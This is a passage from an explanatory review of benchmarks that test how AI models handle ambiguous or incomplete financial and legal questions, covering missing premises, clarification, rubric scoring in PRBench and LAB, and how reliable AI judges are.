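The none-of-the-above version is a better test because it gives credit for rejecting every definite answer. All five models did worse on it than on the revised questions, especially in Chinese. But a model can choose "none of the above" without detecting that a premise is missing. It may assume the premise without stating it, work out the original answer, and choose "none of the above" because that answer is not listed.

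To separate these cases, Dai and colleagues also checked whether eight open models' explanations identified the missing premise. In English, GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" 89.1% of the time but named the premise only 20.7% of the time. In Chinese, it named the premise 1.1% of the time. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for financial reasoning, named the premise most often, 42.5% of the time in English and 41.1% in Chinese. Six of the eight models averaged more than 80% confidence in their English answers. The other two were less confident but chose "none of the above" on only 12% and 4% of the English questions.

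The figures for the open models may be unreliable. Three of these models, including GPT-OSS-120B, have the same accuracy, to two decimal places, on the revised and none-of-the-above questions in both languages. This is unlikely to be a coincidence because the correct choices differ, and the paper may have printed one set of results twice.

### Altered queries and unusable documents

A user may ask a sound question but mistype it or upload the wrong report. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) introduced FailSafeQA, which tests how models handle such problems with long financial documents. Some items change the wording of a query but keep its meaning, so the model should still answer correctly. Others omit the document or supply an irrelevant one, so the model should say that it cannot answer from what it has.

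The *robustness* score measures whether a model handles altered queries. The *context grounding* score measures whether it keeps to the facts in the document and avoids inventing an answer when they are missing. A model that answers every question could be robust but poorly grounded, and one that refuses them all would be useless even though it never invents a figure. A third score, *compliance*, therefore balances the two, much as an F-score balances precision and recall.

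On FailSafeQA, Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct had the highest compliance score, at 0.81, and the best context grounding, but its answers were not robust in 17% of the test cases. Writer developed both the model and the benchmark. That doesn't invalidate the result, but a developer's idea of good behaviour can shape both its model and its test. The scores date from early 2025 and are of historical interest only. Reporting the scores separately is still useful, because a single accuracy figure would not show whether a model failed by refusing a misspelled query or by answering from an irrelevant document.

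### Pairing each question with two correct answers

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) covers questions with several readings. Its 173 items, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, are based on the filings of 61 companies. It distinguishes five kinds of ambiguity.

| What is ambiguous | Example of two readings | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The whole company or one division | 94 |
| Metric | Profit under accounting rules or the company's adjusted profit | 63 |
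| Revenue recognition | All revenue or only revenue recognised at a single point in time | 9 |
| Period | Fiscal year or calendar year | 7 |
| Version of the filing | Original or restated figures | 0 |

The choice of accounting basis can change the answer considerably. Workday's operating income grew by 126.8% under standard accounting rules and by 26% on the company's adjusted basis. The benchmark has no items on filing versions and very few on periods or revenue recognition, so it mostly tests two of the five kinds of ambiguity.

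Each item has a *default* reading, which a non-expert would supposedly assume, and an *intended* reading, which counts as correct. A hidden note specifies the intended reading without giving the answer. For the Meta question, the note says that the user wants the consolidated result for 2023.

The model can search for a passage, which contains both figures, and can ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the hidden note. The table shows how often the five models tested on all the items gave the intended figure.

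| Model | Search only | Search and questions | Given the passage and the hidden note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3% | 11.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |

When the models had to clarify the question themselves, none scored above 28.9%. Given the intended reading, the three OpenAI models scored 93% to 95% and the two Qwen models 90% to 92%. Being able to ask questions helped only GPT-5 and lowered the scores of three others. In a pilot on 50 items with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 44% when it could ask questions and 46% when it could only search.

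Wang and colleagues also marked the same answers against the default reading, which they argue an ordinary benchmark would have used as its key. GPT-4o's score with search only rose from 12.1% to 37.0%. An answer key with only one reading can therefore make a model look three times as accurate without any change in its answers.

### Where the clarification goes wrong

The models usually failed after asking an on-topic question, and rarely because they hadn't asked one. GPT-5 asked at least one question on 98.8% of the items, and 86% of its questions addressed the right kind of ambiguity. An on-topic question followed by a wrong answer or none accounted for 67% of GPT-5's outcomes and 89% of GPT-4o's.

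Wang and colleagues describe this mainly as a failure to use the user's reply. GPT-4o's transcripts support that description, because in 87% of its errors it gave a non-committal response, such as a request to specify the exact period, after the user had already replied. GPT-5-mini gave a figure on only one of the 173 items. It kept asking open-ended questions, which the simulated user could not answer because it was limited to yes or no. When the researchers let the user answer freely on 50 items, GPT-5-mini still got none right.

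The 86% for GPT-5 counts any question that mentions the right kind of ambiguity, even in passing. Only 6% of its first questions were mainly about that ambiguity. Suppose a user wants Meta's consolidated income and the model asks, "Do you mean the Family of Apps result for fiscal 2023?" If the user says no, that answer doesn't show whether the division or the year was wrong.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 20.2% to 1.5% when it had to ask four questions before answering. LexPilot similarly found that irrelevant questions made models worse at predicting court decisions.

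The items may explain some of the low scores. GPT-5 wrote them, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini then made ten attempts to answer each one without the hidden note. The researchers dropped an item if at least two attempts reached the intended answer and reading, but this removed only about 1.5% of the items they tested. The basic design probably matters more, because the intended reading always differs from the one a non-expert would supposedly assume. The benchmark therefore favours models that do not default to the first plausible reading.

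A human test shows how strong this effect may be. Two people with financial training received 50 of the questions, with passages that contained both figures. For each question, they could ask one yes-or-no question of their own. They gave the intended figure 30% of the time, whereas choosing between the two at random would have scored about 50%.

The labels are also debatable. In the Meta item, the default reading is the Family of Apps division, although most people who ask about a company's income presumably mean the whole company. Five annotators who saw only the questions and passages chose the default reading 66% of the time. The benchmark measures whether a model can recover the reading that the item's author assigned, which is related to understanding a real user but easier to define.

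The results on revenue recognition are weaker still, because there are only nine such items. Wang and colleagues audited them and found that most did not offer two figures that a non-expert would plausibly mean by "revenue", so the fact that no model ever asked about it is weak evidence of a blind spot.

### One fund, several returns

Yadav and colleagues calculate an answer for each reading of a question, so they do not have to guess which one the user intended. In their HDFC Flexi Cap example, the question does not specify whether the user means the Direct or the Regular plan, among other things.

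| Holding | Measure | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan, gains stay in the fund | Three years, annualised | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, gains stay in the fund | Three years, annualised | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, with payouts | Three years, annualised over the dated payments | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, 5,000 rupees a month | Five years, annualised over the dated payments | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one lump sum | Five years, annualised | 15.67% |

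The third row shows why a number can mislead when its basis isn't stated. The investor who takes payouts has a higher annualised return than one who leaves the gains in the same plan, but ends up with 144.1 rupees for every 100 invested, compared with 147.9, because the payouts leave the fund early and stop growing there.

For fund returns, Yadav and colleagues count an ambiguity only if it changes the answer by more than 5% of the correct figure or 0.5 percentage points, whichever is larger. The tolerance for the Direct plan is $0.05 \times 14.72 = 0.74$ points, and the gap between the plans is 0.75, so the paper's opening example only just qualifies. For one other fund, it made no material difference whether the investor paid in a lump sum or monthly, so ignoring the distinction was not an error.

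The tolerance is partly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues use a similar rule with a tolerance of 1%, so a question whose two readings give answers 3% apart would count as ambiguous in their benchmark but not here. Someone with a large investment may care about a difference too small to count under either rule. Still, some tolerance is necessary, because almost any financial question would be ambiguous if trivial differences counted.

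### Three ways to end up with the wrong reading

Study 1 tested what models do with a figure whose label is unclear. In one question, the user asks for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning the money investors put in minus what they took out. A lookup tool returns a record with a field called "growth" and the value 84,955. That value is the monthly change in the funds' assets, which also reflects market movements. GPT-4.1 reported it as a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), 2.9 times the true figure of 29,329 crore.

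Three older models gave 126 answers to questions of this kind, and 96 were wrong. When the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, 7 of 126 were wrong. Four of five further models did at least as badly as the original three. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong on 38 of 126 and mostly pointed out the problem or asked about it.

The labelled records in this comparison have clearer field names than the ambiguous ones, but they also contain the requested figure, which the ambiguous ones lack. Yadav and colleagues therefore tested three small models on records with clearer field names that still lacked the requested figure. When the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method, answers that mislabelled a figure fell from 42 to 10 of 54. When it contained a closely related figure, such as the change in assets, they fell only from 59 to 57 of 72. Clearer field names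 help, but they do not stop a weak model from giving a figure the name that the user expects.

Study 2 gave eleven current models real records for ten funds. Some questions did not specify the investor's plan, and others did not specify whether the investor had paid in a lump sum or monthly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the missing detail in every answer that could be clearly classified. Of 713 answers, 149 chose a reading without saying so, and five other models produced 140 of those.

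Even when answers showed both plans, the order usually followed the table, with 130 of 145 answers beginning with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a milder fault because both figures are present and labelled. The researchers did not test whether readers act on the first figure. Grok 4.7 also called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed it first and in none that listed it second.

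Some models also filled in missing information with a standard assumption. The investor wrote of having "been investing" since 2021, which suggests regular payments, but all 81 clearly classified answers that ignored how the investor had paid in assumed a lump sum.

Study 3 looked at this problem in detail, using facts about the investor. In one case, an investor sells a holding in a debt fund that cost 500,000 rupees and has gained 52,835. An investor who lives in India receives the full 552,835 and settles the tax later. For a non-resident, the fund withholds 30% of the gain plus a levy of 4% on that tax:

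$$52{,}835 \times 0.30 \times 1.04 \approx 16{,}484.$$

The non-resident therefore receives about 536,350 rupees. When the investor's profile did not state their residency, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the figure for residents in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing.

Models also sometimes answered wrongly when they had the relevant fact. In another set of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's non-resident status in all 15 runs, but in 14 of them it repeated a calculation tool's figure for residents. GPT-4.1 could state the 30% rule when asked but did not apply it unprompted. In a second case, about tax on an equity fund, it used a rule that India had replaced in July 2024. Putting the current rule in the prompt corrected this in all 5 runs.

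Yadav and colleagues warn that the studies show how these failures arise but do not measure how often they occur. They chose the main models for Study 3 because those models had failed in earlier trials, and the study has only two cases. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they did not select for failing, looked up the necessary facts and answered correctly in all 20 runs. The figures in Study 1 are illustrative, and nobody measured how often real users leave out their plan or residency. The 96 wrong answers out of 126 are good evidence that an ambiguous label can mislead a model, but they are not an estimate of how often financial assistants mislead customers.

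### Which responses should earn credit

Yadav and colleagues rank asking the user for clarification below both answering from the investor's records and giving labelled alternatives, and they rank declining last. Declining is right in the net-inflow example because the record contains only the change in assets, and clarification from the user would not produce the right figure.

The other benchmarks reward a narrower range of responses. RealFin's none-of-the-above questions give credit only for rejecting every option. One of the questions with a missing premise asks what an auditor should do after discovering fraud, without saying which auditing standards apply. An adviser could usefully state which standards most likely apply and answer on that assumption, but a multiple-choice test cannot give credit for such an answer.

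FinInteract requires the model to reach the one intended figure, and its other scores reward questions about the right ambiguity. For the Meta question, the reply "$46.75 billion for the whole company, or $62.87 billion for Family of Apps" would serve most users at once, but the scoring does not clearly credit it. Every item is ambiguous, so the benchmark cannot penalise a model that asks when it should answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for matched controls, including mild ambiguities that do not change the answer.

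Asking the user to clarify has advantages when a query has many readings. If a fund has two plans, an assistant can give both returns in a sentence. But the median FinInteract item has four plausible readings, and 45 items have about twelve. A list of twelve figures would be hard to use, and one well-chosen question could rule out most of them.

A benchmark could allow for both approaches by storing a calculated answer for every reading, as Yadav and colleagues recommend, and recording what the assistant could have known about the user. The assistant would then earn credit for giving two labelled figures if it couldn't have known the investor's plan, but lose credit for asking about the plan if the answer was already in the investor's records. The marker would still have to notice when the assistant had chosen a reading without saying so, which AI judges often miss.

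## Scoring disclosure of uncertainty, risk and limits with expert rubrics

Much of the advice that lawyers and financial professionals give has no answer key, unlike a fund's return, which a researcher can calculate for every reading of a question. Two lawyers could write different but equally sound memos on whether a client should accept a settlement. Memos could also go wrong in different ways, for example by misstating the law, missing a deadline or leaving out the chance of losing at trial.

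Experts can grade such answers by comparing two and choosing the better one. *JudgmentBench*, a legal benchmark from 2026, applies both this method and rubrics to the same tasks so that researchers can compare the two methods. A preference produces a ranking, but it doesn't record whether the expert chose a memo for its law, its warnings or its style. With a rubric, the expert marks yes or no for each point separately.

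Rubrics can also penalize omissions, which calibration scores can't do. A rubric for the memo on breaking a lease can include the criterion "states the date by which the tenant must give notice", and a memo without the date fails that criterion. The AI judge then only has to check for the date, rather than notice unaided that it is missing.

### How PRBench works

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write the 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks in *PRBench* (2025). Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The legal contributors all have a law degree, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. The contributors based the tasks on their own use of chatbots and on what clients ask them. The intended user is a non-expert in 47% of the legal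 tasks and 26% of the finance tasks.

In about 30% of the tasks, the professional first had a conversation of up to ten turns with an open model. The rubric applies only to the last reply, so a model can earn marks for asking a good question but never gets an answer.

The professional then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the task, each a true-or-false statement about the answer. Each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. The weight is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it should not, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code. The professional picked one of six levels before choosing the exact weight.

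| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer does not adequately address the question |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the answer clearly better but is not strictly required |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | An optional extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor problem or a digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
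| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | An error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, marks each criterion separately as met or not met. Its marks agreed with experts' about as well as two experts' marks agreed with each other.

Experts who had not written the tasks accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is good evidence for the criteria in the rubrics, but it hardly shows whether any important ones are missing, since an expert could accept all 16 criteria for a task and still think it needed another about a serious risk.

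Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the professionals to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. This makes grading easier, but PRBench probably has fewer questions like the wet-floor one, where the user doesn't name the state, as a result.

### The criteria for uncertainty and disclosure

Each criterion belongs to one of eight categories for law or one of seven for finance, and four categories are common to both. Most categories concern accuracy, reasoning and usefulness, but three concern disclosure.

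*Handling Uncertainty*, which applies to both fields, covers how an answer deals with incomplete or ambiguous information. An answer can earn marks for explicit assumptions, clarifying questions or alternative scenarios. This is much closer to how a good adviser would respond than choosing "none of the above", as in RealFin.

*Risk & Ethical Disclosure* applies only to law. It covers pointing out limitations, adding disclaimers where needed, avoiding misleading or unsafe advice, and following the rules on unauthorised practice, which restrict who may give legal advice.

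The finance category, *Risk & Regulatory Disclosure*, covers financial and compliance risks that arise from the user's request or from the methods the answer describes.

None of the three definitions mentions conflicts of interest, which are central to Regulation Best Interest, although an individual criterion could cover them. The categories also don't compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, and a model could list its assumptions carefully in every answer and still be badly calibrated.

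One published finance task illustrates the criteria. The user wants to keep a bank's liquidity coverage ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. The ratio is the bank's high-quality liquid assets divided by its expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress. The user asks which early warning triggers to set and which steps to take, but does not describe the bank's assets or credit lines.

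The Handling Uncertainty criterion gives 7 points for stating at least five of seven assumptions. The seven include the size of the bank's secured credit lines, the currencies it needs and where it holds its assets. The Risk & Regulatory Disclosure criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least two cut-off times, such as the closing time of the central bank's payment system or the deadline for settling currency trades.

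The first criterion gives full marks to an answer that lists five assumptions in a single line, but none to an answer that states four of them and explains how each would change the plan. The second covers useful operational detail that the bank would be at risk for overlooking, but most people wouldn't call it disclosure. A bare list would satisfy both criteria. The rubric guide in *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems in professional work unprompted, advises rubric writers to test action rather than acknowledgement. It recommends checking whether an answer proposes a way to reduce a risk, rather than whether it predicts the risk.

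Akyürek and colleagues chart how often each category occurs but give no percentages in the text. In the bank task, the two categories account for 2 of the 17 criteria and 13 of the 124 available points (about 10%). One task is not enough to estimate their share across the benchmark.

A published legal task has no criteria for Risk & Ethical Disclosure. In it, a lawyer asks how to defend a client who filmed a police officer outside his home in New Hampshire and now faces a wiretapping charge. The rubric has more than 20 criteria, mostly on the relevant law and how it applies to the facts. Leaving out disclaimers is reasonable when the user is a lawyer, but the choice was up to the rubric's writer.

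*LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, leaves less to the judgment of individual rubric authors. Its experts first agreed on standards in eight areas, including information seeking, responses under uncertainty, and ethics and safety. For each question, they then wrote general criteria based on these standards and other criteria specific to the question's facts. The shared standards should make authors less likely to forget to include disclosure in a rubric.

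### Two ways to calculate a score

Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A negative criterion counts as met if the answer contains the fault it describes. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights and $N$ the sum of the negative weights without their minus signs. PRBench's main score for an answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{P}.$$

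A model's overall score is its average over all tasks, or 0 if that average is negative. For the category scores, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which they call *min-normalised* because it sets the worst possible answer to 0:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i + N}{P + N}.$$

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights of +10, +7, +4 and −8, so that $P = 21$ and $N = 8$. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but commits the fault that the fourth penalises gets $10 + 4 - 8 = 6$ points. Its main score is $6/21 = 0.29$ and its min-normalised score is $14/29 = 0.48$.

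| Answer | Points | Main score | Min-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three positive criteria, no fault | 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets the first and third, commits the fault | 6 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Meets none, commits the fault | −8 | −0.38 | 0 |

The second formula has the advantage of depending less on how criteria are worded. If the author replaced the −8 criterion for a fault with a +8 criterion for avoiding it, the second answer in the table would get 14 of 29 points. Its main score would rise from 0.29 to 0.48 without any change in the answer, while its min-normalised score would stay at 0.48.

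The disadvantage is that an empty answer scores $8/29 = 0.28$. If all of a task's criteria in a category are negative, an empty answer gets full marks there because it commits no faults, while the main formula can't score the category because $P$ is 0. This matters for Risk & Ethical Disclosure, whose definition includes avoiding misleading or unsafe advice. Authors may well have written that part as a list of faults, in which case a model could do well in the category without disclosing anything.

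It also makes scores in different categories hard to compare. A model might earn half the positive points in each of two categories and commit no faults in either. It would score 0.50 in the first if that category has no negative criteria, and 0.75 in the second if the negative weights there are as large as the positive ones. The second category would look like a strength, although the model did equally well on the positive criteria in both.

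In its summary of the results, Scale AI describes Handling Uncertainty and Supplemental Insight (relevant information beyond the main question) as clear weak points for all five models it shows. That may be right, but Akyürek and colleagues note that Supplemental Insight would naturally have less negative weight than the accuracy categories. If the same is true of Handling Uncertainty, the scoring formula would explain part of the difference in scores. Comparisons between models within one category are safer, because every model faces the same criteria.

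### The 2025 results and the current leaderboard

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models available in 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored highest, with 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "hard" subsets of 300 finance and 250 legal tasks, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37. These scores are lower partly because those subsets contain the tasks on which the same 20 models had the lowest average scores.

Different models led different categories. GPT-5 came first in Handling Uncertainty in both fields and in legal and financial accuracy. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, an xAI model, led Risk & Ethical Disclosure by a wide margin, with Mistral Medium second. Mistral Medium's total on the legal tasks was about nine points out of 100 below GPT-5's, so its strength in disclosure isn't apparent from the totals alone. A model can gain in this category by adding useful warnings or by committing fewer of the listed faults,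 and the category score doesn't distinguish between the two.

In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale Labs' leaderboards in both law and finance, with 61.56 out of 100 in law and 59.54 in finance. Scale Labs' more detailed legal page, *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, lists GPT-5 Pro at 49.89. This matches its score of 0.50 on all 500 legal tasks, so the top legal score has risen by about 12 points in a year. The same page still lists 0.37 as the current best on the hard legal tasks, and comparing that with 61.56 would make the progress look about twice as large as it was.

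The legal page gives a total score for each model but no category scores. An earlier version, Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, had no category scores either. The published category results therefore still cover only the 2025 models, and the leaderboard can't show whether Muse Spark 1.3 handles uncertainty better than GPT-5 did.

Some newer models also score lower than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.58, compared with 52.27 for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-6 Astra, at 48.36, scores about the same as GPT-5 Pro. Opus 5.5 may state the law less accurately, leave out more risks, or simply write shorter answers that meet fewer criteria. The difference would matter to a law firm, but the total score is consistent with all three explanations.

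Other researchers could fill the gap, because the tasks and criteria are public and the code for Scale AI's *PRBench* saves the results for individual tasks. An independent check would also be worthwhile because Meta, which makes the leading model, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Public tasks can end up in training data, so Scale AI keeps a private set to monitor this.

### Accuracy can outweigh a missing disclosure

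In the bank task, an answer that meets every criterion except the two on assumptions and cut-off times gets 111 of 124 points, or 0.90, far above any model's average. The bank's treasurer would receive a detailed plan with no indication that it depends on, for example, credit lines of a certain size. If the bank's lines are smaller, the plan may fail during the shock it was meant for.

Giving disclosure a higher weight would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the formula adds a fixed value for each criterion the answer meets, regardless of what else the answer contains. In the wet-floor case, stating New York's three-year limit helps if the answer also warns about public owners. Without that warning, the statement is still correct but could lead the injured person to wait too long and lose their claim.

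A rubric author can use negative criteria to handle some of these combinations. For the wet-floor question, a criterion could subtract 10 points if the answer gives the three-year limit without mentioning public ownership. But the author has to foresee the combination. Under PRBench's guidelines, each criterion should also test a single aspect, and no mistake should be penalised twice. Rewarding the warning and also subtracting points for its absence would come close to breaking the second rule.

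### When one failed criterion fails the task

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, uses stricter scoring in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026. LAB tests *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools for searching files, running code and editing documents. The agent gets the documents for a client's matter and has to produce the finished legal work. It passes only if it meets every required criterion, so good legal analysis cannot make up for a missing citation or fact.

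Harvey's first results are very low. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports scores on a separate, unpublished set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 5.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 4.2%, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Models from several developers graded each answer, and Grupen and colleagues averaged the results to limit any one grader's bias.

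The best model varied by practice area, and Grupen and colleagues conclude that law firms should use several. This may well be good advice, but it also suits a company that sells software to firms that might otherwise buy directly from one model developer. They also report that agents which checked and then revised a draft passed 1.5 percentage points more often on average. That is a large difference when the best model's pass rate is 7.1%, but it is only a correlation, and better models may revise more.

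According to Grupen and colleagues, LAB's rubrics specify the facts, conclusions, citations, structure and "analytical moves" that a passing answer needs. Their description doesn't mention uncertainty or disclosure. "Analytical moves" could include pointing out that a document is missing from the file, but that possibility isn't enough to classify LAB as a disclosure benchmark.

LAB does include tasks where recognising gaps should help. *Recursa* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves, describes LAB's "Firm Knowledge" tasks, which are set in an invented law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 files. The agent must find evidence scattered across the files and work out whether it is complete and current. An agent that does this well might still not report a gap it found, and the all-pass rule would penalise the omission only if a criterion required the agent to report the gap.

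The pass rates look much worse than the work they describe. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports both kinds of score on LAB's 1,251 public matters, which have a median of 57 criteria each. Its best systems met about 90% of all criteria, but none passed more than 12% of the matters. Suppose a system had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 57 would be

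$$0.90^{57} \approx 0.0025,$$

or about one matter in 400. The best systems did much better than that, which suggests that failures cluster in the harder matters. Even so, a system with independent errors would have to meet 98.8% of the criteria to pass half of its matters.

All-pass scoring fits how a law firm would use the work, because a partner looking for one missing deadline among 57 points must check them all. *Legal Research Bench*, a 2026 test in which agents research US law, uses the same rule to measure reliability, which partial credit can obscure. Under this rule, leaving out a required disclosure fails the task, just as leaving out a required fact does.

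But the rule discards a lot of information, because an answer that misses one formatting requirement gets the same mark as a blank one. It also magnifies grading errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer with 57 criteria will pass only about 56% of the time.

A compromise is to make only some criteria compulsory, as KWBench's guide does for the insights that separate a correct answer from an incorrect one. PRBench has most of what it needs to do the same, because it already labels some criteria as critically important. PRBench defines these as criteria an answer must meet to adequately address the question, but its formula only deducts points when an answer fails one. The table applies three rules to the bank task, which has four criteria with a weight of +10.

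| Answer | PRBench's main score | All criteria required | Only the +10 criteria required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Misses only the definition of the ratio (+10) | 0.92 | Fail | Fail |
| Misses only the assumptions and cut-off times | 0.90 | Fail | Pass |
| Meets only the four +10 criteria | 0.32 | Fail | Pass |

The answer that omits the assumptions passes under the compromise because the rubric's author gave the criterion for stating them 7 points, which makes it "important" but not essential. The author gave 10 points to the definition of the liquidity ratio, which a bank treasurer presumably knows. Compulsory criteria protect the user from a missing disclosure only if the rubric's author considers that disclosure essential.

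## How far graders and reference answers can be trusted

Requiring a disclosure helps only if the grader notices when it is missing. PRBench relies on an AI judge for this, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the judge's marks with experts' marks. Two experts and three candidate judges marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks, one criterion at a time.

The comparison uses *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

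$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of criteria on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a criterion as met. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 60% of the criteria as met and agree on 80% of all the criteria. By chance they would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.52)/0.48 = 0.58$.

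| Grader | Macro-F1 | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts about as well. o4-mini agrees with an expert slightly more than a second expert does when measured by kappa, and slightly less when measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). So the judge seems about as good as another expert, but this is a fairly low standard. If the marks were split as in the example above, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that two experts disagreed on about one criterion in five.

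Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Random slips by experts would largely cancel out over PRBench's 19,356 criteria. But if the judge consistently accepts a bare mention of a risk as an explanation of it, the error will always favour the same kind of answer.

The 93.9% acceptance rate for PRBench's criteria measures whether experts approve of a criterion, not whether they apply it in the same way. Two experts could both accept the criterion "explains the main risks of the plan" and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

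### Agreement on particular kinds of criteria

The published agreement figures pool the marks for all criteria. There is no separate figure for Handling Uncertainty or for the two disclosure categories, and these could be much lower than the total. Suppose a tenth of the criteria concern disclosure, and each grader marks 60% of both groups as met. If the judge's kappa is 0.65 on the other criteria and 0 on disclosure, the pooled kappa is

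$$0.9 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.585,$$

which is about what the two experts achieved. The judge could therefore mark disclosure no better than chance and still look as reliable as an expert.

That is an extreme case, but large differences between kinds of criteria do occur. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions. The judges first decided whether each answer attempted the question, then marked the 1,139 attempts on three further points. This table uses Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two graders.

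| What the judges decided | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer attempt the question? | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Is its conclusion correct? | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Does it include the essential conditions? | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |
| Do the source passages support it? | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |

The judges gave the same support label to 84.3% of the attempts, but they labelled 86% of the attempts as fully supported, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. They disagreed much more about which answers lacked support, and the main reason to use a judge is to find those answers.

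These figures measure only how much the AI judges agree with one another. No legal expert checked the labels, and all four models could make the same mistake. PRBench's disclosure criteria might also be easier to mark than average, since some only require the judge to count items on a list. Scale AI could check this with the marks it already has, because every criterion has a category label.

### When a wrong answer matches its source

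Yadav and colleagues tested AI judges on the mistake they call frame collapse, using 162 answers from their first study. In that study, a model received one record with an unclear field name. Of the answers, 61 were acceptable because they were right, pointed out the problem or included a question about it. Another 44 were *mislabels*, which give a figure the name the user asked for although it measures something else. There were also 52 *silent readings*, which use a different interpretation without disclosing it. The other five confused dates.

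Yadav and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the main judge. They varied whether they told it which reading the user intended and whether they showed it the data behind the answer. In some conditions they also gave it a dictionary, written without reference to the question, that explained what each data field measures.

| Knows the intended reading | Sees | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
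|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question and answer | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Also the data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Also the data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Also the data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Also the data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

With the dictionary, the judge identified 91% of the mislabels, whether or not it knew the intended reading. With the data alone, it identified 39% when it knew the reading and 52% when it didn't. (The instructions also differed slightly between these conditions.)

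The net-inflow example explains why giving the judge the data helped so little. The figure that the model called a net inflow is listed in the record as "growth", but the record alone doesn't show what "growth" measures, so checking the answer against it doesn't reveal the error. The judge passed 43 wrong answers with the data and only 18 without it. Matching numbers may have made wrong answers more likely to pass, but the increase came from a few questions and could be chance.

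The dictionary did not solve the problem of silent readings, where an answer picks one interpretation of a vague question without saying so. With the dictionary but not the intended reading, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42 of the 52 such answers. These are harder to fault, because each answers the question under a legitimate interpretation, and the judge arguably followed its instructions to check whether the answer addressed "the question as asked". When it was given both the dictionary and the intended reading, it passed none, but a judge checking answers for real customers would not be told what each customer meant.

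False alarms would also be a problem in practice. With the dictionary but not the intended reading, the judge rejected 28% of acceptable answers and stopped 56% of wrong ones. If a tenth of an assistant's answers were wrong, the judge would stop 56 wrong answers and about 250 acceptable ones in every thousand. The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary questions, since every question in this test came with an unclear record. A smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also given the dictionary and identified only 24 of the 44 mislabels.

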